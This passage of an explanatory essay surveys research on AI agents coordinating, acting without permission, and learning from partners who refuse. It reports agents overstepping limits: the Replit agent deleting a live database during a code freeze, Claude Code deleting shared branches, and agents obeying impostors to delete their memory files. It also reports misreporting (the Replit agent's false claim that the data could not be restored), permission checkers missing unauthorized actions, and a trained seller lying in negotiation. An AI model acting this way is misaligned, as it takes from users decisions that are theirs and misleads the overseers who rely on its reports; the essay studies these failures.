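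In Muku's main test, one agent changes an invoice field from dollars to cents and renames it, while another writes code that adds up invoices. With Claude Opus 4.8, the merged program never worked when the agents had no coordination, or when the second agent got a vague warning that someone might be editing the file. With the planner, it worked all 15 times. But the planner also told the second agent exactly how the field would change, and that information alone might have been enough. Muku acknowledges that the test doesn't separate the effect of the planner from the effect of that information.

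The planner also needs to know in advance which files each job will touch. CooperBench had a planner divide its tasks into separate regions of code, but 12 of 14 merges still conflicted because nobody knew exactly which lines would change until the agents had written them. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes assignments that can change as the work proceeds, with software to enforce them, but its larger test on CooperBench tasks was planned and not yet run.

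*AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by replacing all free-form messages with structured records. Its agents build whole programs in teams of three. Before writing a module, an agent declares what the module will contain, how other code should call it and what it will return. The software turns this declaration into a placeholder that teammates can use immediately. When the agent submits its work, the software rejects any code that doesn't match the declaration. If the agent changes the declaration instead, teammates who depend on it can't finish until they have read the new version.

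With Claude Opus 4.6, the software found at least one mismatch in 54% of the tasks in one set. Agents from 2026 therefore still often submit code that differs from what they declared, but here the software catches it before a teammate's work fails. The software reads the code without running it, so it can catch a missing function but not one that gives wrong answers.

Xue and colleagues tested five models on three sets of tasks. On average, a single agent's programs passed 47% of the checks, compared with about 41% for a team using free-form messages and 52% for a team using the structured records. Claude Opus 4.8 followed the same pattern on one set, scoring 65% alone, 51% in a team with messages and 68% in a team with the records. But teams using the records produced 46% more text and code than a single agent did.

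On easy tasks, a single agent still did best. When Xue and colleagues let the leader choose the team size, it assigned only one worker to 39 of 104 tasks. One worker finished those tasks in 46% less time than three workers did, with the same scores.

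## Agents that act on permission nobody gave

A programming agent depends on its teammates, and also on the person who gave it the work. Suppose the concert organiser asks an AI agent to write an announcement for everyone on the mailing list. The agent writes it and also sends it. The organiser might well have agreed to that, but the agent presumed approval without asking, much as the organiser had presumed the hall owner's.

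### What users complain about

In October 2026, Mittal, Neville and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, published *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study of complaints about delegated work. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI. They read some of the posts to list the kinds of failure, used a language model to look for kinds they had missed, and ended with 23 categories. GPT-5.1 then sorted the whole collection and found 4,367 posts that described at least one failure, containing 6,623 separate reports. The researchers checked its work against 95 posts that two of them had labelled by hand. Averaged across the categories, 95% of the failures it reported were correct, but it missed about a third of those present.

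| What the agent did | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed or expected course | 763 | 11.5% |
| Did work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a serious step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |

Only some of the reports in the two largest groups concern approval. An agent presumes approval when it ignores "ask before editing", but not when it ignores "run tests first". Similarly, some agents replaced an approved plan with another, while others just skipped a routine check. The 276 reports of agents taking serious steps without asking come closest to presumed approval.

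The percentages are shares of the reported failures, and nobody knows how many tasks went well. People also post about some failures more readily than others. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users short descriptions of the failures and asked which they had encountered. The resulting ranking had almost no correlation with the Reddit ranking (0.031). For example, 13 of 16 people had encountered an agent that flattered them or apologized too much, but this made up only 1.3% of the Reddit reports. The figures of 276 and 81 also don't show that agents ask too rarely. The participants rated needless questions among the least serious failures, so users may not bother to post about them.

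In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their permission into 286 tasks for a controlled test. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum, but not post there from the user's account. Agents could consult a simulated user throughout, who refused the forbidden action if they proposed it. Across 24 combinations of model, settings and agent software, agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0% in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% in the rest, though the tasks that prompted a question may also have been easier to get right. The 19.2% doesn't measure how often agents overstep in everyday use, because the researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had already gone wrong.

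### Asking the wrong person

An agent that asks for approval can get it from someone who has no right to give it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with email accounts, file storage and access to the chat platform Discord. Each agent had an owner, but other people could write to it too. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

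A researcher who was not the owner of an agent called Ash emailed it a secret and then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails and eventually suggested resetting the whole email account. The researcher agreed, and agreed again when Ash double-checked, but the owner knew nothing about it. Ash then wiped its local email setup, which the owner had to reinstall, while the email itself stayed on the provider's server.

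Another researcher changed their Discord display name to the owner's. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash checked the account's permanent ID and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and followed the impostor's instructions to delete the files that held its memory and settings.

In a third episode, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that a thief had taken over the owner's Discord and email accounts. Both agents rejected the story, which was indeed false. But to check it they asked the Discord account, and they took its reply, "I am still me, your creator", as proof. A thief would have said the same. If t is the chance that someone has stolen the account, the chance after the reply is

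t × P(reply | stolen) / [t × P(reply | stolen) + (1 − t) × P(reply | not stolen)]

If a thief would be as likely as the owner to give the reply, the probability of theft stays at t after the reply. Agents that thought a theft 10% likely before asking should have thought it 10% likely afterwards. They needed an answer from a source the thief could not control, such as a phone call.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues argue that these agents do not reliably understand whom they serve or what they owe to everyone else, and so tend to satisfy whoever writes most urgently or most recently. The researchers were looking for failures and did not estimate how common they are. The agents also behaved inconsistently. When someone other than their owner asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira did it, although both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same owner.

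### A database deleted during a freeze

The best-known case of an agent acting without approval happened in July 2025. SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit's agent, which writes software from requests in ordinary language. SaaStr had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, and says it gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. Tom's Hardware quotes one instruction: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission."

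The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then wrongly told SaaStr that nobody could restore the data. SaaStr says the agent ran the destructive commands after some of its database queries came back empty. The company accepts part of the blame, because it had not realized its test version and live app shared one database.

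Replit responded by giving each app separate databases for testing and live use. The agent can use only the test database unless someone changes the setting. Replit also added a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but change nothing. Like Waymo's new rule for school buses, the separate databases limit the damage without requiring the software to get better at judging what people want. SaaStr doubted that the changes would enforce a true code freeze.

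Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several less dramatic cases involving the company's programming agent, Claude Code, adapted from its incident log. When a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

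### Three possible faults

At least three faults could lead an agent to delete those branches. It may have wrongly predicted that the user would approve. It may have interpreted a real permission too broadly, since "clean up" does allow some deleting. Or its plan may have gone straight from finding old branches to deleting them, with no separate step for approval.

The remedies differ. Better information about the user would improve a forecast, and a record of exactly what each permission covers would make it harder to stretch. An agent with no approval step needs one, perhaps in the form of software that won't run the command until the user has answered. To find out which fault is at work, researchers could change one thing at a time and see whether the agent still acts:

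| Possible fault | What to change | What the agent should then do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecast | Mention that the user was unhappy about a similar deletion last month | Stop or ask |
| Stretched permission | Replace "clean up old branches" with "list old branches", but make clear that the user wants them gone | Stop or ask |
| No approval step | Require the agent to record who approved each deletion | Stop or ask, though it has learned nothing new about the user's wishes |

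These tests would overlap a little. News of last month's complaint, for instance, also suggests a narrower reading of "clean up".

Some existing results suggest that models can recognize the limits of a permission but don't always check them before acting. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios with a proposed action and four choices: act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. The models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user's request no longer covered the action. But when they had to carry out the tasks with tools, every model stopped to ask less often than it had when judging the scenarios. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

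The difference may arise because a model that has "ask for permission" on a list of choices does not have to generate that option itself. But the tool version did not show the models the proposed action, so some of them may have chosen a milder one that needed no approval. Three of the models followed written rules with 97% to 100% accuracy when the rules stated what to do.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar dependence on explicit wording. It tests whether programming agents do more than the user asked on harmless tasks, such as tidying up files. According to a survey of the field, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but overstepped 17.1% of the time when the prompt did not. The survey suggests that the agent was matching the wording of that statement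 instead of working out the limits of the task. But the statement also indicates what the user would approve, so an agent predicting approval would respond to it too.

The best evidence that AI models read too much into a user's permission comes from a program that checks an agent's actions. Claude Code can send a proposed command to a second model, which allows or blocks it. This checker allowed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but found "approval-shaped evidence" in the conversation, such as the user's approval of a similar earlier action, and treated it as approval for this one. The agent that proposed the action may have made the same mistake, but these results can't show whether it did.

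The evidence is weakest for the explanation that agents wrongly predict what the user would approve. If agents overstepped because they had judged the user's wishes hastily, more reasoning should help, but Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference, with 19.3% of runs overstepping at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. A direct test would record the agent's estimate of whether the user would approve just before it acted, then ask the user. For the Replit deletion, the only evidence is the explanation the agent wrote afterwards, which is a poor guide to what led to the deletion, especially since the agent had just given a false account of whether the data could be restored.

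### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the organiser's agent has finished the announcement and puts the chance that the organiser would approve sending it at 95%. Sending it is worth 1 if the organiser wants it sent. If not, it costs 50, perhaps because it advertises a date that the hall's owner hasn't confirmed. A question costs 0.1, for the interruption. Sending the announcement at once is worth

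0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55

If the agent asks first, and the organiser reads the draft and answers reliably, a refusal costs only the interruption:

0.95 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.85

Never sending the announcement is worth 0, so sending it at once is worse, even though the organiser would probably have said yes.

In general, let p be the chance of approval, L the loss from an unwanted action and c the cost of asking. Asking is better when

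(1 − p) × L > c

If a mistake loses 50 and asking loses 0.1, the agent should ask unless p is above 0.998. A forecast of 99.9% would justify sending the announcement at once, but if the true figure were 99%, asking would be better, and few forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish 99.9% from 99%. If the agent could undo a mistake, losing only 1, it should act without asking even when p is 95%, because acting at once would be worth 0.90 and asking 0.85.

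### The case against constant questions

The calculation assumes that the organiser reads the draft. People who have to answer dozens of questions a day often stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to run a command. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

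If the user notices an unwanted action with probability r, asking is worth

p − (1 − p) × (1 − r) × L − c

When r is 17%, asking about the announcement is worth about −1.2. When r is 5%, asking is worth about −1.5, hardly better than sending the announcement without asking. Asking beats doing nothing only if the organiser catches at least 66% of unwanted announcements.

Frequent questions can also lead people to switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. Anthropic's alternative is to let the checker decide. The checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, though the testers might have read more carefully if their own projects had been at risk. Anthropic also sells Claude Code. Its figures suggest that people do consider some questions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts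 work, though poor plans may account for some of the rejections.

Checkers are also better at detecting dangerous actions than unauthorized ones. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in three widely used programming agents on actions that went beyond the user's request, such as deleting files that belonged to someone else. The checkers approved 54% to 93% of these actions. A command to delete a file can look ordinary when the checker has no information about who owns the file.

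### Why a predicted yes is not a yes

Better checkers would not solve this problem, because an agent that accurately predicts someone's consent still does not have it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a woman who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent archives and deletes some of them itself. She loses nothing important, but the agent makes a decision that was hers to make. In their test, agents overstepped about as often when it caused no direct harm (20.8% of runs) as when it did (17.9%), and a test that counted only harm would have missed the harmless cases.

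The calculation above gives no weight to whether the user gave permission. We could subtract a penalty, k, for acting without it, even when the user would have agreed. With a perfect forecast, acting at once is then worth 1 − k and asking is worth 0.9, so the agent should ask whenever k is more than 0.1. Someone who cares only about results would set k at zero, while someone who regards consent as a requirement would reject the calculation altogether, because it lets enough convenience outweigh a person's right to decide.

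A small study suggests that many users would not set k at zero. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an agent for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing the student first. All 20 students named this as a risk, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. When they rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first, on a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks.

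One student admitted telling the agent to send the email, but still wanted to see it first in case they wanted to add or remove something. Asking lets the user change the action, and an agent that only predicted whether the user would say yes or no would miss those changes, even if its predictions were perfect. The survey asked students to name the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invited complaints. It also shows only that these students disliked the agent acting without asking, not whether doing so is wrong.

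The students didn't want constant questions either. Pochampally and colleagues suggest letting people set rules in advance, such as always asking before sending an email but never before searching files. Setting such a rule is real consent, given once for many actions, and so is choosing to rely on Anthropic's checker. In August 2026, Anthropic began making the checker the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Users who have it for that reason receive a notice, but it is less clear that they have consented.

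No set of rules will cover every request. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a standard for the remaining cases. An agent told to "cancel my reservation" may go ahead if a full search finds only one. If there are two, it can ask which one the user means, or cancel one and mention the other while the user can still reverse the cancellation. The paper also cites a principle of American agency law, under which someone who should realize that an instruction has conflicting interpretations is ordinarily not authorized to act on it. By that principle, the agent told to "clean up old branches" should have asked which branches the user meant, even if the user would very probably have said all of them.

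## Training agents with partners who refuse, err and differ

Rules about when to ask can stop an agent from acting without consent, but they don't teach it to expect that people may refuse, make mistakes or want something else. An agent has to learn this, but many kinds of training never give it the chance.

### How training can leave refusal out

Write π for an agent's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, and S(x, y) for the score that players with policies x and y earn together. In self-play, where the agent's partners are copies of itself, training looks for the π that maximises

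average of S(π, π)

Because both players follow π, any change to the agent's behaviour also changes its partner's. When the players share a score, this comes close to the joint calculation from the concert example, which chose the owner's answer as well as the organiser's action.

Suppose a cook in *Overcooked* has ten onions to get to a pot. An onion left on the counter is worth 3 if the partner picks it up and nothing if not, and an onion carried to the pot is worth 2. Some partners always pick onions up and the others never do. The cook can leave every onion on the counter, carry every onion to the pot, or leave one on the counter first and see whether the partner picks it up.

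| Share of partners who pick onions up | Always pass | Always carry | Pass one, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 50% | 15 | 20 | 24 |
| 10% | 3 | 20 | 19.2 |

The top row applies once the copies in self-play have learned to pass onions and pick them up. Passing blindly and checking first both earn 30 points, so training gives the agent no reason to learn to check. If half the partners leave the onions where they are, checking first earns 9 points more than passing blindly.

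Training can also hide refusal by grading plans on how well they read. This is an argument that no study seems to have tested directly. Developers train many language models on people's ratings of their answers. If someone rates a concert plan before anyone has written to the hall's owner, the rating can't depend on what the owner says. A plan with a date, a programme and a poster may also look better than one that waits for a reply and keeps the garden as a backup.

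Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* that models concede too much in negotiations because they are trained on ratings from people who reward agreeable answers over sound strategy. They compared ordinary models with one they trained on profits, but did not train the same model on ratings, so the ratings may not be the cause. Careful raters could also mark down a plan that has no fallback.

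Developers now also train models on results that a program can check, such as whether a maths answer is right. This avoids rewarding writing just for sounding plausible, but a maths answer doesn't need anybody's agreement, so this training won't necessarily teach a model about refusal either.

### Partners with different habits

An obvious remedy is to train agents with many partners. The 2019 cooking study used a model that imitated human players, which required recordings of people. Strouse and colleagues avoided the need for recordings with a two-stage method called *fictitious co-play*.

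In the first stage, researchers train several agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start. These agents tend to settle on different conventions, such as which way to walk round the kitchen. The researchers keep the finished agents and also some earlier, clumsier versions of each. In the second stage they freeze this whole collection and train a new agent with a partner drawn from it at random for each game:

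average over partners of S(π, partner)

Now π appears only once, because the partners no longer change to suit the agent. The agent therefore loses points whenever it relies on a habit that its partner doesn't have. It can't see which partner it has drawn, so it has to work that out from how the game is going.

With new partners, both people and AI players, these agents scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play, in an ordinary population, or with a model that imitated a human. People also strongly preferred playing with them. The method corrects for agents' reliance on private conventions and their assumption that partners are perfectly skilled. But every training partner was still trying to earn as many points as possible.

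### Partners who want something else

In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a simulated kitchen that accepts two orders, a soup of three onions or a soup of three tomatoes. The tomatoes are farther away, so onion soup is the better way to earn points. Every agent in the fictitious co-play collection learned to make only onion soup, so the final agent never practised with a partner that made tomato soup. When a human partner began a tomato soup, the agent added onions, and the mixture was worth nothing.

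The agent's problem was that it had no experience of a capable partner with a different aim, not that it had misjudged the person's skill. A concert organiser who assumes that every hall owner wants the income is in the same position.

Yu and colleagues' remedy gives each practice partner a *hidden reward*, which only that partner receives:

hidden reward = w₁ × (count of event 1) + w₂ × (count of event 2) + …

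The events include picking up an onion and delivering a soup, and the weights w are random. Suppose a partner gets 20 for delivering any soup but loses 5 for each onion it handles. A three-onion soup that it makes alone is worth 5 to it, and a tomato soup is worth 20. This partner will make tomato soup even if that takes twice as long.

The researchers draw many sets of weights. For each set, they train a partner that pursues its hidden reward alongside a second agent that pursues the game's ordinary score. Many of the partners behave alike, so the researchers select a group with varied behavior and train the final agent with it. The final agent is still rewarded only for the ordinary score, but its partners may be pursuing something else.

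They also proved that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward can account for it. But the proof allows any reward function, while the experiments used weighted counts of events that the researchers had chosen. The proof also covers only partners whose behaviour stays fixed, which excludes someone who stops helping because the agent has blocked the way three times.

Even so, the new agents scored higher than earlier ones with both simulated humans and real people, and the real people rated the new agents the most helpful. The improvement was even larger with partners the researchers had hand-coded to have strong preferences.

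### New partners in new kitchens

These methods usually train and test an agent in the same kitchen. In November 2026, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* described Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), a method that varies both the partners and the kitchens. CECP keeps the two stages of fictitious co-play. A program generates kitchens with the onions, pots and serving areas in different places, and each partner learns by self-play across all of them. The final agent then practises with six of these partners and their early, middle and late versions, again in many kitchens.

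CECP also requires the agent to predict, at every step, what the kitchen will look like next, given its own action. That depends partly on the partner, so a good prediction requires some forecast of the partner's move. Without this task, agents from separate training runs did clearly worse with each other.

In a simpler game, varying the surroundings during training wasn't enough to prepare agents for new partners. Two agents earn points only when both stand on the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play or fictitious co-play with fixed goals failed when the researchers moved the goals. Self-play with many goal positions solved that problem, but when the partner was also new, these agents earned only about half as much as CECP agents.

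The researchers also recruited 73 people online. Each person played one 200-step game with each of six kinds of agent, in random order, in either *Coordination Ring* or *Counter Circuit*. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five in both kitchens, and people rated it the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. It did so even though it had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five had trained in the kitchen where they were tested.

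CECP agents also changed their plans to suit the partner. In one *Coordination Ring* situation, the upper pot needed one more onion and the nearer, right-hand pot needed two. With a skilled partner, the agent usually put its onion in the nearer pot and left the partner to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it walked to the upper pot and finished that soup itself. A planner that assumed its partner would help would have used the nearer pot with either partner.

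The varied kitchens and the prediction task probably account for much of CECP's lead. Gessler and colleagues had already found that practising from more varied positions helps agents cooperate, even when they practise only with themselves. More variety among the partners doesn't seem to explain the lead. When the researchers measured how differently the practice partners acted in the same situations, CECP's scored 0.299, against 0.309 for fictitious co-play and 0.429 for the most varied collection.

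CECP's partners all learned to maximise the shared score, so none of them had a competing preference, such as one for tomatoes. The 73 human participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to cook. The study is good evidence about strangers with different habits and skills, but much weaker evidence about people who would rather not take part.

### Planning close to human play

The second method starts from records of people's behaviour and adds planning. Meta's AI researchers developed it for *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player who controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. One player's army can support another's attack, but only if their orders match exactly, so support is wasted if the other player doesn't order that attack. The researchers used a version in which the players cannot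 talk.

Most games end in a draw. Each player then scores the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. If all seven players are equally good, each averages 14.3%.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players, winning all 13 games as Austria and averaging 73% as France, the harder side. In the full game, one DORA scored only 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built from human games, while one SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs.

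Even two DORAs from separate training runs couldn't work together. One scored 7.5% when playing with six copies of the other, and the other scored 3.2% when the roles were reversed. Each run had apparently produced its own conventions about who attacks and who supports. An agent with different conventions gets little help from the other players, even if it plays well by its own.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had a way to keep planning within human customs. They first trained a network to imitate people, which gives the probability τ(a) that a person would choose each action a. The planner then looks for a policy π that maximises

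expected value − λ × KL(π, τ)

*KL divergence* measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(π, τ) = sum over actions of π(a) × log(π(a)/τ(a))

It is zero when the two match, and it grows as π favours actions that people seldom choose. The number λ sets how much that distance costs. For one player, with everyone else's play held fixed, the best policy makes each action's probability proportional to

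τ(a) × e^(value of a / λ)

When λ is zero, the planner ignores the human record and takes the most valuable action. When λ is very large, it copies people, including their mistakes. Suppose that in some position people defend 80% of the time and attack 20%, and that defending is worth 1 and attacking 2. The planner would always attack if λ were zero, and would defend about 80% of the time if λ were very large.

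| λ | Chance of defending | Chance of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 65% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | 78% | 22% |
| Very large | 80% | 20% |

With λ at 1, always attacking has a value of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, so it scores 0.39. Copying people has no penalty and scores 1.2. The mixture in the table scores about 1.3.

The planner computes such a policy for every player on the board, so the formula also serves as its partner model. This model predicts that others will play roughly as people do but avoid the worst blunders. The players who chose 0 in the number-guessing game had in effect set λ to zero for everyone else.

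Jacob and colleagues tried several values of λ. With λ at zero, the planner was strong but predicted human moves poorly, while pure imitation predicted them well but played weakly. With λ at 0.1, the planner predicted people as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. At 0.001, it scored about 5% more than with no penalty and predicted people better. In chess, a related search method correctly predicted 54.3% of moves by fairly strong players, compared with 53.2% for imitation alone. People plan ahead, so a model that includes some planning can describe them better than one that only imitates.

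### Sixty-two people and one hidden agent

One value of λ can't describe everybody. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that treats the others as a mixture of types, some with a high λ and some with a low one, and plays with a low λ itself. It therefore expects fairly human behaviour from others and looks for a strong reply to it. The researchers used this calculation throughout self-play to train two agents, both called Diplodocus.

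They tested them in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. Four agents played 50 games each:

| Agent | Assumption about the other players | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Mixture of types, all kept fairly close to human play in training | 27% | 1 |
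| Diplodocus-Low | Mixture of types, some much freer in training | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | They play exactly like the imitation | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | They play as it does | 13% | 32 |

DORA, which had beaten experts at the two-player game, scored slightly below an equal share. Like the human-aware agent from the 2019 cooking study, BRBot learned a best response to imitations of people. In games among AI agents, BRBot scored 18%, while the two Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%. In games with people, the difference was within the margin of error. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the tournament alone doesn't clearly show a difference in strength between Diplodocus and BRBot, or show that Diplodocus beats the best human players.

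Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

This is better evidence about unwilling partners than the cooking studies. In *Diplomacy* the other players are rivals who help only while it suits them, and the records of human games include many players who declined to help or changed sides. The gain carried over to real people in the game the agents had trained for. A new task would need its own human records, as chess and Go did. The method also can't supply reactions that the records lack. If the imitation model gives an action a probability of zero, the formula keeps it at zero for any λ above zero, however much the person would gain from taking it.

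### A seller that pays for a refusal

Language models can learn from other parties' refusals by trial and error. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues trained one to sell products to several buyers at once. It practised from the start with three buyers competing for one product, whereas the freight program trained in isolated negotiations.

The seller knows its own cost and the public list price. It can send the three buyers seven messages in total, and no more than three to any one of them. Each buyer has a secret budget. One can pay 40% to 55% of the list price, another 65% to 80%, and the third 100% to 115%, in random order. All three open with an offer of 25% to 30% of the list price, so the seller learns almost nothing from the first offers. The buyers can turn down a price, make a counter-offer or leave.

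At the end, the seller's reward is

(sale price − cost) / (list price − cost)

with a maximum of 1. It gets 0 if there is no sale, and −1 if it breaks a rule, for instance by offering to sell below cost. Under this reward, each refusal uses up a message that the seller could have spent on someone else. A persuasive message that doesn't lead to a sale earns nothing.

The seller was a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, and it learned in three phases. In the first 12 rounds of training it mostly learned not to sell below cost, which it had been doing in about a quarter of its negotiations. From then until about round 30 it learned to close more deals, but at prices barely above cost and with whichever buyer was easiest. After that it began to try several buyers, hold out for the list price and see who raised their offer. By the end, 97% of its sales went to the buyer with the largest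 budget, up from 56% at round 30.

One test product had a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75. Before training, the model wrote to only one buyer and sold for $19.00. After training, it asked all three buyers for the list price. One raised its offer from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the model accepted.

Liu and colleagues tested the seller on 128 new products, first in the same kind of market and then in a different one. The second market had five buyers, nine messages, budgets from 40% to 115% of the list price, and no restriction on first offers.

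| Seller | Sales, familiar market | Reward, familiar market | Sales, new market | Reward, new market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 | 83% | 0.58 | 71% | 0.54 |
| Same model, untrained | 36% | −0.15 | 74% | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 68% | 0.12 | 95% | 0.40 |

Some of the improvement over the untrained model came from learning to obey the rule against selling below cost, not from predicting buyers. But GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, never sold below cost either, and it still earned much less than the trained seller. Contacting buyers doesn't help much unless the seller learns from what they do. In the familiar market, GPT-5.1 contacted nearly all the buyers but sold to the one with the largest budget only 38% of the time.

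The trained seller also had a weakness in the new market, where it missed more than a quarter of the possible profitable sales. A profitable sale must nearly always have been possible, because GPT-5.1 made one in 95% of negotiations there. Liu and colleagues call the trained seller's behavior strategic selectivity, and it did earn the most overall. But it may also have kept expecting buyers to raise their offers as they had in training. One of the three training buyers could always pay the full list price, while in the new market there was sometimes no such buyer.

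The gains carried over to new products and partly to a new mix of buyers. However, all the buyers came from the same AI model. Those in training were three copies with different budgets, and those in the new market were versions from three stages of the model's training. No people took part in these tests, and a person offended by a third demand for the full price might leave when the model would make another offer.

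### Refusals that the population never makes

All three methods depend on a collection of recorded or simulated partners, and people may refuse in ways that the collection doesn't contain. Adding more partners won't help if they all refuse too rarely, as simulated users often do. In the concert example, booking the hall and the musicians was the better plan only if the owner's chance of agreeing was above 0.64. An agent that practised with a thousand different owners, 90% of whom agreed, would learn to book the musicians first. If real owners agreed half the time, the agent would lose 2 points per concert compared with choosing the garden.

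The reasons for refusing also matter. A cook with a hidden preference for tomatoes refuses onions consistently from the start, while a hall owner might agree in March and withdraw in May because the organiser has become a nuisance. An agent trained only on the first kind of refusal may learn to check once and then stop checking.

An agent can also fail to learn varied responses from varied partners. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, warn that agents meant to learn several styles of cooperation often end up with one dominant style. They add a reward for making the styles distinct. This could help an agent respond differently to different partners, but the agent can't learn from it about kinds of partner it has never met.

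Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, answer the objection differently. They argue that large collections of training partners make agents robust but leave them slow to adapt to anyone outside the collection. Their agent instead learns to use a record of its recent games with its current partner. In training, it sees games between a partner with hidden preferences and an agent that has learned the best response to that partner, then predicts what that agent would do in a new situation. With a new partner, it starts with an empty record and improves as they play more games, without further training.

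This agent did better with unfamiliar AI partners than agents trained on collections of partners, and people rated it a preferred teammate. But the unfamiliar partners came from the same process of random weights and events as the training partners. Learning from recent games also requires a partner who keeps playing. An agent that misjudges a cook's tastes can do better in the next game, but an organiser who learns that the owner dislikes noise after paying the musicians has already lost the money. For plans like that, training has to include partners who refuse late, when refusal is expensive.

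### Better forecasts can also serve manipulation

An agent that predicts people well can also use its predictions against them. When a planner weighs each possible reply by how likely it is, more accurate prediction helps it find actions that bring about the reply that serves its goal. That calculation does not account for whether those actions are honest or whether the reply is good for the person who gives it.

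Suppose the organiser learns that the owner almost always agrees when told, falsely, that another hall is interested. The lie raises the chance of a yes from 0.5 to 0.9 and makes plan A worth 8.6, compared with 6.2 for the honest visit with a plan for the noise. An organiser who maximises this value will lie unless lying carries a penalty of more than 2.4.

Liu and colleagues' seller learned something similar. It told the buyer in the example, "I cannot accept less than list price", and then accepted $32.50. The statement was false, since the seller's cost was $18.75, and training had rewarded the result, though many people would call this ordinary haggling and the buyer stayed within budget. Liu and colleagues measure success as the share of the available profit that the seller gets. They name *predatory anchoring*, where extreme opening prices skew the deal, as a possible problem if buyers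 and sellers train against each other, but they didn't examine whether the buyers were treated fairly.

This risk justifies care about what agents are rewarded for, but it doesn't justify keeping them bad at predicting people. An agent that predicts people poorly still affects them, as the Google car did when it pulled out in front of the bus. The risk also depends on whose interests the reward includes. When two cooks share a score, misleading the partner usually loses the agent points too, but a seller can gain by misleading a buyer into paying more.

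One possible safeguard is to restrict how the agent may use its forecast. The negotiation software already has access to the seller's true cost and gives −1 for an offer below it. It could also penalise statements that contradict this cost, such as "I cannot go below $34.99". The seller could still ask for $34.99 or decline to name its lowest price. Training might then produce statements that are true but misleading, which are much harder for a program to detect.

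## Testing whether an agent allows for refusal

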